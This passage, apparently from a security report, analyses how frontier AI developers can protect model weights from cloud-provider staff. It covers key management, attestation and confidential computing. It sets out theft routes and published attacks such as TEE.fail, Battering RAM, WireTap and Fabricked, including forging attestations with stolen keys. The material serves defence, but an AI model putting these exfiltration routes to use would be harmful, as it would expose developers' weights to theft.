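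AWS as a company can still change its own software. Its Service Terms allow it to apply patches and upgrades. It must make reasonable efforts to announce scheduled maintenance in advance, but it doesn't have to give notice of emergency maintenance. Liguori presents it as a benefit that AWS can update Nitro in the background without affecting customers. This does help with security fixes, but it also means that a developer would probably not notice a harmful update. The developer's access graph should therefore keep an edge from AWS's update system to every server that holds plaintext weights.

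Nitro does little to stop provider employees from reaching weights through storage and encryption keys. AWS does not name S3 among its services without operator access, so whether employees can reach weights this way depends heavily on who controls the key.

Some AWS staff also still have physical access to the servers. AWS relies on procedures to control who enters its data centres, and NCC Group did not examine those procedures. Customers cannot inspect the servers either, because AWS's Service Terms make them waive any right of physical access. AWS also sells Outposts, which puts Nitro hardware in a customer's own building. The customer is then responsible for the building's physical security, but must still let AWS personnel in to maintain the equipment.

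Finally, attestation depends on AWS itself, which designs NitroTPM, runs the hypervisor beneath the measured server, and operates the key service that checks the result. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), an analysis of AWS's isolated compartments inside virtual servers, assumes that the hypervisor is not malicious. EC2 instance attestation requires the same assumption. If AWS's systems were compromised, they could report the correct measurement for a server whose memory somebody was reading. A developer can run the check on its own computers, but it would still be checking a statement signed by AWS's systems.

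## Does it matter who holds the encryption keys?

A server without logins protects the weights it is running, but an engineer could still copy the encrypted checkpoints in storage. Whether she can read them depends on who controls the key.

### Two keys for one checkpoint

Developers commonly protect a checkpoint with envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays inside the key management service (KMS), encrypts the data key. Let d be the data key, k the key in the KMS, and Enc(k, x) the result of encrypting x with k. Storage then holds

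Enc(d, weights) and Enc(k, d).

To load the model, a server sends the short second item to the KMS, which decrypts it and returns d without revealing k. The server then uses d to decrypt the terabytes of weights itself, so the KMS never handles the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this means decrypting requires "authorization in the KMS API policy" instead of knowledge of the key. The key's policy therefore largely determines who is in K, the set of people who can have the key service decrypt the weights. Anyone who can edit the policy is also in K.

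In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's example, an intruder takes over a developer's administrator account on AWS. He finds the encrypted weights in a bucket, looks up which key protects them, gives himself permission to use it, and decrypts the weights. He never breaks any encryption or steals a key. An access graph therefore needs an edge to the key from everyone who can change its policy, including people who don't currently have permission to decrypt.

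The data key needs protection too. A server that has d can decrypt the checkpoint again without calling the KMS. If someone copies d, changing the policy on k won't stop them from using it, so the developer has to encrypt the weights again with a new data key. Re-encrypting doesn't help if they have already copied the old file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that a thief may take encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them, so it is still worth limiting who can copy the bucket.

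### Where the key service can run

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the KMS. One is inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated area designed so that the host and its operators can't read its memory.

| Placement | Who might still get the key used | What the developer has to build |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own KMS | The developer's cloud administrators; the provider's key-service staff and software | Very little, since the service may already support enclaves |
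| A KMS the developer runs outside the provider | The developer's KMS administrators; staff of any company that hosts the KMS | A secure KMS, a protected network connection and a correct check of attestations |
| A KMS inside the TEE | Anyone who can change the enclave's code or defeat its hardware | A secure KMS and a way to keep the key when the enclave stops |

The provider's own KMS is the most convenient, but the encrypted weights and the means of decrypting them are then at the same company.

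Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a KMS on the developer's own machine eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. This holds if the attacker controls only the cloud account. The developer's KMS administrators can presumably still change its rules, but the developer employs them and can list them. If the developer rents the KMS machine from a second cloud company, that company's staff become new hidden nodes. Even so, a theft from storage would usually need a dishonest person at each company, and the two would have no common manager to direct them.

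A secure KMS is hard to build, and a small developer could easily end up with one that is less secure than the one it was trying to avoid, for example by checking attestation signatures incorrectly.

If the KMS runs inside the TEE, the key never leaves the protected area. RAND calls for this isolation at SL4 and SL5, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret that as effectively requiring the KMS to run inside the TEE. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the developer may have to keep one running all the time with the key in its encrypted memory. If that enclave stopped and no other had a copy, the key would be lost.

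### Can a provider use a key that it cannot read?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that a cloud provider could bypass its own key policies, and write that the provider "essentially has access" to a cloud-native key management service. The providers' own documents describe strong hardware protections against this.

Hardware security modules (HSMs) create and use customers' keys. They are tamper-resistant devices, and AWS says nobody can export a key from them. According to AWS's *Encrypting Data-at-Rest and Data-in-Transit*, the service uses a key only when it receives an authorised request from a customer.

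That protection depends on where AWS checks the request. AWS describes KMS as a layer of web-facing host computers in front of a layer of HSMs. Every request arrives at a host, and AWS checks it with the permission system it uses for the rest of its cloud. If that check happens outside the HSM, as this description suggests, someone who could change the checking software might be able to make an HSM decrypt a data key without a request from the customer. AWS's *Internal communication security* describes authenticated connections between hosts and HSMs, which should stop an impostor but might not stop a genuine host running altered software.

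Microsoft's Managed HSM guards against access by Microsoft staff more directly than its standard Key Vault does. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* explains that the service handles requests and checks permissions inside hardware enclaves, which Microsoft's operators can't read even with physical access to the host. Each customer has a dedicated group of HSM partitions, which Microsoft can't recover without secrets that several of the customer's people hold offline.

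Managed HSM also has its own permissions for using keys, separate from Azure's general ones. Someone who exploited the Entra flaw to become a Global Administrator would not automatically have gained permission to decrypt, but could probably have taken over the account of someone who had it.

Microsoft still supplies the service, so a developer has to trust the code inside the enclaves. Customers can get cryptographic proof that a key was created in the HSM and is used only there, but this does not prove that every use was legitimate.

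"Essentially has access" therefore seems fair for the provider as a whole, but too strong for an individual employee, who would have to get past the hardware and several colleagues. A cloud-native KMS gives a lot of protection to a developer that is mainly worried about a dishonest engineer, but a developer worried about the provider itself, or about a government that could compel it, has good reason to keep the key elsewhere.

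### Releasing the key only to approved software

An ordinary key policy identifies the caller by its credentials, which an intruder can steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design combines attestation, which EC2 servers also support, with a temporary key that protects the data key on its way back:

1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in its own memory.
2. It obtains a signed attestation document, which contains a measurement of its software and the temporary public key.
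3. It sends the document and the encrypted data key to the KMS. Programs on the provider's host carry the messages, but the connection is encrypted.
4. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with the ones that the developer has approved.
5. If both are correct, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the private key that can open it.

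The enclave sends Enc(k, d) and receives Enc(p, d), where p is the temporary public key. Anyone who copied the reply as it passed through the host would be unable to use it.

AWS KMS supports this for isolated Nitro Enclaves and for servers that use NitroTPM. According to AWS, a normal decryption request returns plaintext, but an attested one returns data encrypted to the key in the attestation document. Customers can see attested requests in CloudTrail.

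In the six-node example from the start, an intruder who stole the server role's credentials could decrypt the weights from his own laptop. If the policy required attestation, his laptop could not produce a valid document, so he would also need to compromise the approved software.

The attestation requirement has to apply to every decryption. If another rule lets an administrator decrypt without attestation, the enclave's security doesn't matter. Anyone who can edit the policy can remove the requirement. The KMS must also refuse enclaves running in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect them.

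Old software is a less obvious problem. Suppose a developer fixes a serious bug in its enclave program but leaves the old version's measurement on the approved list. An attacker could start the old version, take it over through the bug and ask for the data key. The old version would pass the check because its measurement is still approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The defence is to remove a program's measurement from the list as soon as the developer retires that program.

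Trail of Bits warns that connecting an enclave to a KMS creates new threats even when the same company provides both, and that some operational risks remain even if the cryptography is correct.

### External keys at AWS, Google and Microsoft

All three large providers now offer an option between a cloud-native KMS and one that the developer builds from scratch. The provider's KMS still receives the requests, but it has to call a key manager outside the provider's cloud to complete them. AWS launched its version, the External Key Store, in November 2022 (AWS, 2022).

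AWS's *External key stores* describes how AWS stores a file under this arrangement. AWS's KMS generates a data key, encrypts it with its own key and sends the encrypted data key to a proxy, a program that the customer runs. The customer's key manager adds a second layer of encryption and returns it. To read the file later, AWS needs the customer's key manager to remove the outer layer before KMS can remove the inner one, so neither side can decrypt the data key alone. The customer can disconnect its key manager at any time.

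But the KMS gives the plaintext data key to the AWS service that stores the file. The service encrypts the file and normally destroys its copy of the data key, although some services keep their copy for a while. The external key controls whether AWS can obtain a data key, but not what AWS's software does with the data key afterwards. An attacker who could change the storage software might save the data keys as they arrived.

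A developer can avoid this by encrypting its checkpoints before uploading them, and AWS lets customers use external keys to do so. The storage service then never needs the data key, though AWS's KMS still handles it briefly when removing the inner layer of encryption. This suits weights well, since a storage service doesn't need to read a checkpoint that only an inference server will use.

Google's version, Cloud External Key Manager, also uses two layers. Google Cloud says the external key never reaches Google and that Google cannot change the permissions in the customer's key manager. It works with Cloud Storage, Vertex AI and virtual server disks.

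Microsoft's support for external key managers is the newest. The company announced a public preview on July 7, 2026, and customers have to ask their account team to turn it on. Fortanix, which sells external key managers, says support begins with Azure Blob Storage, where a developer on Azure might well keep its model checkpoints.

AWS and Microsoft both advise most customers against external keys. AWS thinks the extra work and the risk of outages will usually outweigh the "perceived security benefits", and Microsoft says the feature is for meeting regulations, "not increasing baseline security". Both have a commercial interest in their own key services, but they are right about the outages. They are less convincing on security because they assume the customer trusts their hardware and software, so their advice doesn't settle the question for a developer that wants to limit that trust.

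### What Google's stated reasons can prove

Google offers an additional control called Key Access Justifications, which attaches a reason code to each request to use a key. The customer can set a policy that allows or denies requests based on the reason given. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, the feature is available only with Assured Workloads, a product for customers with regulatory or sovereignty requirements. Some Assured Workloads packages let customers block requests, while others only let them see the reasons.

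The table lists the main codes from Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* and the effects of denial from Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*.

| Reason code | When Google uses it | What happens if the customer denies it |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS | The customer uses its own data | The customer's service becomes unavailable |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION | Automated systems index, cache or back up data | The customer's service becomes unavailable |
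| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | Google works on the customer's support ticket | Staff may be unable to resolve the rare tickets that require sensitive data |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google troubleshoots its own systems | The service is less reliable and Google may struggle to recover from outages |
| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Google investigates or recovers from an outage | No effect described |
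| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google checks for security problems, fraud or abuse | No effect described |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google responds to a legal demand | No effect described |

A developer could allow the first two codes and deny the rest. If Google received a legal demand for a checkpoint, its staff could still copy the encrypted file, but the key manager should deny the decryption request. The same rule would stop a storage engineer from opening the file while troubleshooting.

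Google also has a catch-all code, CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING, for when an internal fault prevents it from giving a precise reason. The code can cover access by the customer or by Google's support staff. Google recommends that customers allow the code, to avoid outages. While the fault lasts, a developer that follows this advice could let in support staff that its other rules exclude.

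Two further codes are useful as alarms. Google puts "MODIFIED" in front of the two ordinary codes for seven days after a Google administrator resets the customer's most powerful account, or after Google uses emergency access on something in the same project or folder. A developer that sees the change can ask what happened.

Google's own KMS enforces the customer's rules for an ordinary Google key, but a key manager from Fortanix or Thales can enforce them outside Google's control if the key is external. The external key manager has to apply the rules when a request arrives, because Google records the reason for the request in its own audit log only after the operation has finished.

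In both cases, Google's systems supply the reason for the request. Customers decide whether to allow access, but they rely on Google's account of why it was requested, even though Google Cloud said when it first announced the feature that it would let them be "the ultimate arbiters of access to their data". That account is probably accurate when an engineer uses the official tools. But someone who could alter the software that assigns the codes might label a theft CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS, which the developer can't deny without shutting down its own service.

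An external key manager keeps its own log of key requests, which gives the developer another check. Suppose a developer encrypts each checkpoint before upload, and its servers load the weights 40 times in a day, making one key request per load. If the external log shows 43 requests, the developer has three to explain, whatever reasons Google gave for them. Counting requests doesn't catch someone who copied the data key during one of the 40 legitimate loads.

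### Two engineers and one external key

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on an encrypted AWS disk, protects the disk with an external key, and attaches the disk to an inference server.

If an AWS storage engineer copies the disk's contents, she gets the encrypted weights and perhaps the encrypted data key, but she can't decrypt either without the developer's key manager. If the key manager accepts only the requests that the developer's server needs, she can't read her copy. The developer can also disconnect the key manager, after which nobody can use it to decrypt her copy.

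Suppose a second engineer can read the server's memory. AWS says this is impossible on Nitro, but it may be possible on other hosts. The engineer finds the weights already decrypted and copies them without sending any request to the key manager, so the key manager's log shows nothing unusual.

Disconnecting the key manager wouldn't stop the second engineer. AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* says the plaintext data key stays in memory for as long as the disk is attached to the server, and AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* says that making the KMS key unusable has no immediate effect on a running server. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, this copy of the data key exists only on one Nitro Card, which limits who could reach it. But the weights are also in the memory of the server and its accelerators, so the developer would have to shut the server down to cut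 him off.

An external key can remove most of the provider's staff from K in the formula (C ∩ K) ∪ M, but it doesn't change M, the people and systems that can read the server's memory. Google Cloud acknowledges the same limit for Key Access Justifications, which controls only the transition from stored data to data in use.

### When the key service refuses or fails

A developer that can cut off the provider's access to a key can also accidentally cut off its own servers. Google Cloud's *Reference architectures for Cloud External Key Manager* calls external keys an "explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and data protection. If the external key manager doesn't answer Google within 150 milliseconds, the operation that needed the key can fail. AWS recommends a network round trip of 35 milliseconds or less.

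Google advises customers to run at least two independent copies of the key manager, each with at least three machines. For keys that serve several regions, it advises doing this in at least two separate places, for a total of at least 12 machines. Microsoft's availability guarantee ends where its service calls the customer's equipment, so the customer is responsible for any failure beyond that point.

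As an invented example, suppose that storage is available 99.99% of the time and the key manager 99.9%, that they fail independently, and that every operation needs both. The combined availability is 0.9999 × 0.999, or about 99.89%. Expected downtime rises from about 53 minutes a year for storage alone to about 9.6 hours.

The practical drawback may be smaller for model weights. An inference server needs the key when it loads the model, then can answer prompts from memory for weeks. If the key manager fails for an hour, running servers should keep working, but the developer can't start new ones or replace any that crash. The worst time for a failure would be after a power cut, when thousands of servers need to load their weights at once. Training is more vulnerable to key manager failures because the software regularly saves checkpoints and may need the key each time.

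Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of especially dangerous models keep the KMS offline by default and connect it only when a server needs to load the weights. An intruder who tried to use the KMS's interface at any other time would get no response. The developer would have to accept slower recovery from crashes, or employ people who could connect the KMS at any hour.

Permanently losing a key is much worse than an outage. Neither AWS nor Google can recover data if the customer loses its external key. On AWS, decryption also requires the matching key in AWS's KMS, and if someone deletes that key, a new one can't replace it. A developer that uses this system for its only copy of a model would therefore lose the model if either key were lost. It can reduce this risk by backing up the external key and keeping a separately encrypted copy of the weights elsewhere, but the people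 who look after them then need their own nodes in the access graph.

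## Does confidential computing take the provider out of the graph?

An external key manager cannot stop someone from reading a running server's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the host can't read.

### What a TEE assumes about the provider

A TEE is meant for customers who don't want to rely on the provider's software. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model, the attacker already controls the network, the buckets that store the encrypted weights, and every machine around the TEE. The attacker could be a hacker who broke in or a provider engineer who had access all along.

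A TEE needs three hardware features to protect its contents from provider staff. The hardware must prevent anyone outside the TEE from reading its memory, even through the host's operating system kernel. It must block debugging tools, which could pause or trace the program inside. It must also sign an attestation of the software inside, so that a key service can decide whether to release the key. Intel's SGX protects a single program this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

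On an ordinary host, a server's memory can be read by anyone who can log in to the host (L), change the software beneath the virtual server (U), or physically attack the hardware (P). A working TEE removes L and U but adds a smaller group (T), who can change the program inside the TEE or the chip's firmware. The provider's staff can still switch the TEE off, but they can't see what is in it.

P is harder to remove. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, as aiming only to ensure that reading a TEE's contents is no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". Meeting that goal depends on the cost of an attack, which has recently fallen a lot.

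Who designed the hardware also matters. When Google or Microsoft rents out a server with an Intel or AMD processor, an engineer who controls the host does not control the chip's design. AWS designed the Nitro System itself, so a developer that uses it as a TEE still has to trust AWS.

### A loader with one job

A TEE also protects a badly written program, so the developer has to control what runs inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a small, generic program that loads a model and runs it:

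1. Software on the provider's host starts the program inside a TEE. The only way in or out is a predefined channel to the host.
2. The host passes in the encrypted weights, which it cannot read.
3. The program sends an attestation to the developer's key service and receives the data key.
4. It decrypts the weights and loads the model.
5. It accepts prompts and returns the model's output.

The program may handle the weights only as running the model requires. It contains no secrets, because anyone could take it apart and find them. The details of a model's architecture arrive with the encrypted files, so a developer can use the same program for many models and seldom needs to change it. Auditors then have a small program to read, and the key service has few approved versions to track.

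Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) described a version the company was working on for its own servers. Most of the inference software stays outside the trusted area, where engineers can change it often. The loader runs in a separate virtual machine and appears to the rest of the software as a "virtual accelerator". It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it.

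Signed programs can still be dangerous in combination. One approved operation might copy a block of memory and another might return a block as output. Each would be harmless in normal use, but together they could leak the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns of these "composition attacks" and points to two defences. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks the sequence of tasks as well as the tasks themselves. Alternatively, a developer could combine operations into larger fixed programs and verify that they can't leak data, alone or together. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it might make the developer's software more complicated.

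The host controls every message that reaches the loader, so a bug in the code that reads those messages could also let an attacker in. Anthropic is considering a limit on how much data can leave a server that holds decrypted weights. RAND's example of such a limit, for researchers who run their own code on the weights, is 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 570 years. A busy inference server would need a much higher limit, which would let a thief copy the weights faster.

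### Getting the weights to the accelerator

Large models run on accelerators, which are separate from the main processor (the CPU). A TEE that covers only the CPU would therefore send decrypted weights to a device outside its protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions, each with two variants.

| Solution | How the weights travel | What the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
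| Native support, accelerator alone | They stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, and the host only forwards them | The accelerator |
| Native support, two TEEs | A TEE on the CPU decrypts them and encrypts them again for the accelerator | The CPU and the accelerator |
| Bridge with exclusive access | They travel unencrypted over a connection that only the CPU's TEE may use | Also the hardware or hypervisor that enforces this rule |
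| Bridge with the whole virtual machine as the TEE | They travel unencrypted to an accelerator attached to the virtual machine | Also the virtual machine's operating system and services |

Native support needs an accelerator that can encrypt, isolate and attest. A bridge works with a wider range of hardware, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it is "not airtight", partly because anyone who can observe the connection might learn something from it. The accelerator must also isolate its own memory and turn off its debugging features.

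Anthropic's 2025 design did not take the provider out of the access graph. The company wrote that the features needed to share encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisor. Attestation would still prove that the loader was running approved code, but people who could change the hypervisor or reach the hardware would remain in the graph.

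### Which accelerators support confidential computing?

Nvidia's support for confidential computing is the best documented. Its first chip with the feature, the H100, shipped in 2023, according to a timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk. Its newer Blackwell chips still depend on a TEE on the CPU to isolate their memory and verify their code, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can therefore undermine the protection of an Nvidia accelerator.

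*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study that reconstructs how Nvidia's confidential computing system works, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. RAND cites a past GPU memory leak, LeftoverLocals, disclosed in January 2024, which let one process read another's data, possibly including model weights.

On Amazon's Trainium, a developer can use AWS's attestation for servers with AI chips. This setup seems closest to the last row of the table. The attestation doesn't show that the chip encrypts its own memory or can prove its own identity.

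A developer should not infer from other products that Google's TPUs or AMD's accelerators support confidential computing. Google's confidential servers with H100s don't show that its TPUs have the same protection. SEV-SNP is a feature of AMD's EPYC server processors and doesn't automatically extend to an AMD accelerator in the same machine. The developer should ask whether the accelerator can attest to its own software and block the host from accessing its memory, and whether it encrypts its links to other accelerators.

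Those links are essential for large models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them just to hold the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and do not cover the links between accelerators in their paper. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires encryption on those links, along with tamper protection for the chips and memory that hold unencrypted data.

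The slowdown also depends on how many chips the model runs on. Suppose encryption cuts the transfer rate from the CPU from 50 gigabytes a second to 5. Loading a 2-terabyte model then takes about 400 seconds instead of 40, which is tolerable because a server seldom has to load the weights. But accelerators that share a model exchange data for every word they produce, so slower links between them would delay every answer. A benchmark on one chip would not show this delay, so a developer should test its own model on the full number of chips before committing to a design.

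### Physical attacks published in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three interposer attacks on TEEs. An interposer is a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard.

| Attack | What the researchers showed | Cost of equipment | Processors affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Someone who watches encrypted memory traffic can recover secrets, including attestation keys | No more than $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon |
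| Battering RAM | Someone who interferes with memory addresses can read and change protected memory | Under €50 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Someone who watches newer DDR5 memory can take attestation keys from fully updated machines | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP |

WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. The two teams' interposers cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), and the $50 figure for Battering RAM in the table comes from KU Leuven. Both attacks worked only on the older DDR4 memory.

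The TEE.fail attack is more relevant to model weights. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers had put the cost of this kind of equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* explains that Nvidia's system relies on the confidential virtual machines that TEE.fail can break. Using stolen attestation keys, Chuang and colleagues ran accelerator workloads outside any TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own.

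The equipment's fall in price matters less for a frontier model than for most targets, because a state that wanted weights worth many millions of dollars could already have paid $170,000. But now a dishonest technician or a small criminal group could afford the attack too.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays that TEE.fail takes about three minutes with the machine but also requires control of the host's operating system kernel. A data-hall technician who can't log in to the host and a remote engineer could carry out the attack together, but neither could do it alone. A provider that keeps these jobs separate therefore gains some protection.

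The attacks have a common cause. According to *TEE Anchor (2026)*, these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address twice gives the same encrypted result. An observer can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel adopted deterministic encryption to raise that limit to 1 terabyte, and told them that it could not repair the encryption on existing processors with an update.

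The chip makers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel did not plan to give WireTap or Battering RAM an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, and pointed to a 2021 paper in which it had described this limit. It said an optional integrity feature on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no mitigations, both in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to the KU Leuven team, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

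The companies are right that they had published these limits. But the limits leave a problem for a developer that uses a TEE because it distrusts its provider, since the provider has physical access. Chuang and colleagues write, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

### Why a stolen attestation key matters so much

RAND reports that many experts consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel (an indirect signal such as memory traffic or power use) because the weights are so large. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights this way, though small models are presumably much more exposed to it than large ones. An attacker targeting a frontier model would do better to steal a key, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes and a 2-terabyte model is roughly 60 billion times larger.

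An attestation key is especially useful to an attacker because it doesn't have to come from the machine that runs the model. According to Chuang and colleagues, a leaked key can sign false attestations on any processor. Suppose a developer's key service releases the data key to any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine that claims to run the approved loader. An attacker could buy such a machine, extract its attestation key at home, and use it to falsely claim to be running the loader, so guards at the developer's data centre wouldn't prevent the attack.

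He would still need the encrypted weights and any credentials that the key service requires. A provider's storage engineer might already have the weights. Let F be the people who can forge an acceptable attestation. With C, K, T and P as before, anyone who can obtain readable weights alone belongs to

(C ∩ (K ∪ F)) ∪ T ∪ P.

The best available defence is to make F smaller. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to particular processors in places known to be secure. Intel points out that a platform's owner can identify its machines through certificates. If the key service accepts only processors on a list of those machines, an attacker can't use a machine at home and has to attack a listed one.

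But in a rented data centre, the provider usually writes the list. *TEE Anchor* proposes a way for organisations to endorse TEEs as protection against physical attacks. This approach is sensible, but it makes the attestation depend partly on the provider's word again. A developer could reduce that dependence by sending its own inspectors to check the list against the machines.

### Attacks that need only software

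Some attacks published in 2026 don't require anyone to open a server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's "Milan" server processors derive their attestation keys. The paper calls such root secrets "the absolute cornerstone of confidential computing". Anyone who obtained one could presumably forge attestations for that chip, so the attack enlarges F without requiring entry to a data hall.

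An attack called Fabricked could let a malicious cloud host read the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The attack relies on motherboard firmware, which cloud providers control. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so the company can't dismiss Fabricked as out of scope, as it did the interposers.

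In the access graph, these flaws restore the edge from the provider's host software to the weights on affected machines. Updates may remove that edge. AMD has fixed at least one problem that it considered out of scope. In December 2025 it released mitigations for a physical-access attack on its security processor, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. A developer should have its key service refuse machines without the latest fixes, but the Milan attack shows that a machine's proof of being updated can be false.

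### What RAND requires for SL4 and SL5

For models that need protection from intelligence agencies and other leading state attackers, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise its conditions:

- The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
- The TEE generates the key that encrypts the weights, and keeps it.
- The code inside the TEE is specified in advance, audited and signed, and the audit confirms that the code does not leak the weights.

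The loader design mainly helps meet the condition about code. A developer can also meet the condition about keys, but only by building a key service inside the TEE. The physical condition is the hardest to meet in 2026, because Intel and AMD exclude these physical attacks from the protections they claim for their TEEs. A developer that rents servers with standard processors does not meet it just by turning on confidential computing.

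*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to this attack, because the attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself. Even at SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked or staffed entrances between public areas and the machines, frequent sweeps for intruders, and routine (for example, monthly) searches for unauthorised devices. A monthly search could find an interposer left in place, but probably not one that an insider installed, used to take a key that still worked, and removed the same afternoon.

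RAND's condition concerns the TEE itself, so guards only partly satisfy it. In most rented data centres the guards also work for the provider, so a developer worried about the provider would want its own people or an independent firm to check the machines.

### Who builds the program inside the TEE?

An attestation proves that a TEE is running a particular program, but not that the program is safe. A provider that builds the program alone could add code that reveals the weights, and a developer that builds it alone could add code that reveals users' prompts, which the provider may have promised to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want both the provider and the developer to be able to read the source code, either by owning it jointly or by publishing it, which would also let users check it.

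Reading the source code isn't enough, because the finished program might not match it. A compromised build server, for example, could insert code that nobody has reviewed. The strongest solution is a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source code into exactly the same program. Let s be the source code and H a cryptographic fingerprint. The developer and the provider each calculate

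H(build(s)),

and compare the results. If the two match, neither company has secretly changed the program during its build. The developer can then add the program's measurement to its key service's approved list.

The whole process has to be reproducible, including the steps that package the program for the TEE. Where this isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or relying on a program that a trusted third party has built and checked.

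A matching result does not rule out a flaw in the source code or in a tool that both companies use. In 2016, researchers showed that build tools for Intel's SGX were downloading components over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. If both companies had received the same tampered-with tool, their programs might still have matched. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend vetting the tools and including as little outside software in the program as possible.

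A developer that rents servers and cares only about protecting its weights faces a slightly weaker requirement. It can build the program itself, since a program it controls doesn't give the provider access to the weights. But it still needs a reproducible build, or at least a review by several engineers, to protect the weights from a dishonest employee on its own build team.

### Who the developer still has to trust

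Even if the TEE works, the developer depends on people and companies that an ordinary access graph leaves out:

| Trusted party | What could go wrong | How the developer can limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| CPU maker | A flaw or a deliberate weakness in the chip or its firmware | Require current fixes; avoid relying on a single TEE |
| Accelerator maker | The accelerator exposes decrypted weights | Ask for outside reviews of its hardware and firmware |
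| Attestation authority | Somebody obtains a signing key and forges attestations | Accept only listed machines |
| Build chain | Harmful code gets into the approved program | Reproducible builds, few outside components |
| Provider's technicians and whoever vouches for the machines | A physical attack, or a false claim about a machine's location | Independent inspections; separate physical and administrative access |

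Confidential computing adds the CPU maker as a new node for most developers. Unmitigated Risk reports that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD's processors checked the signatures on microcode, the low-level code that runs inside the chip. The flaw let an attacker load malicious microcode on machines that used SEV-SNP. The discovery shows the value of outside testing, but also that a provider's host can sometimes influence the chip that is supposed to keep it out.

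An attestation authority vouches for machines much as a certificate authority vouches for websites. Both of Intel's TEEs depend on a single Intel-signed component for attestation, according to Chuang and colleagues. Attackers breached one certificate authority, DigiNotar, in 2011 and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users, according to RAND. RAND thinks attacks on signing keys this important are probably possible only for very well-resourced attackers, including the states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

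The chip maker and the provider are often separate companies, which is an advantage. A government that can compel the provider may not be able to compel the chip maker, and a manager at the provider can't order a change to the processor. This advantage largely disappears when the provider designs the chips or when both companies are subject to the same government.

### What is in use and what is still a plan

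According to Unmitigated Risk, AWS, Google and Microsoft offer confidential computing on CPUs, and Google announced confidential servers with H100 accelerators in May 2025. Blockchain projects also use TEEs to protect valuable secrets. Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on software from several of these projects, including BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month. Some of the projects have since begun to check where a machine is located or to allow access only from listed processors.

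The existence of these products doesn't show that any developer runs a frontier model entirely inside a TEE. Anthropic was building a system based on the loader design in 2025, but said the work was at too early a stage to predict what features would result. It was also exploring key servers that other parties would run independently, which would spread the decision about which machines to trust.

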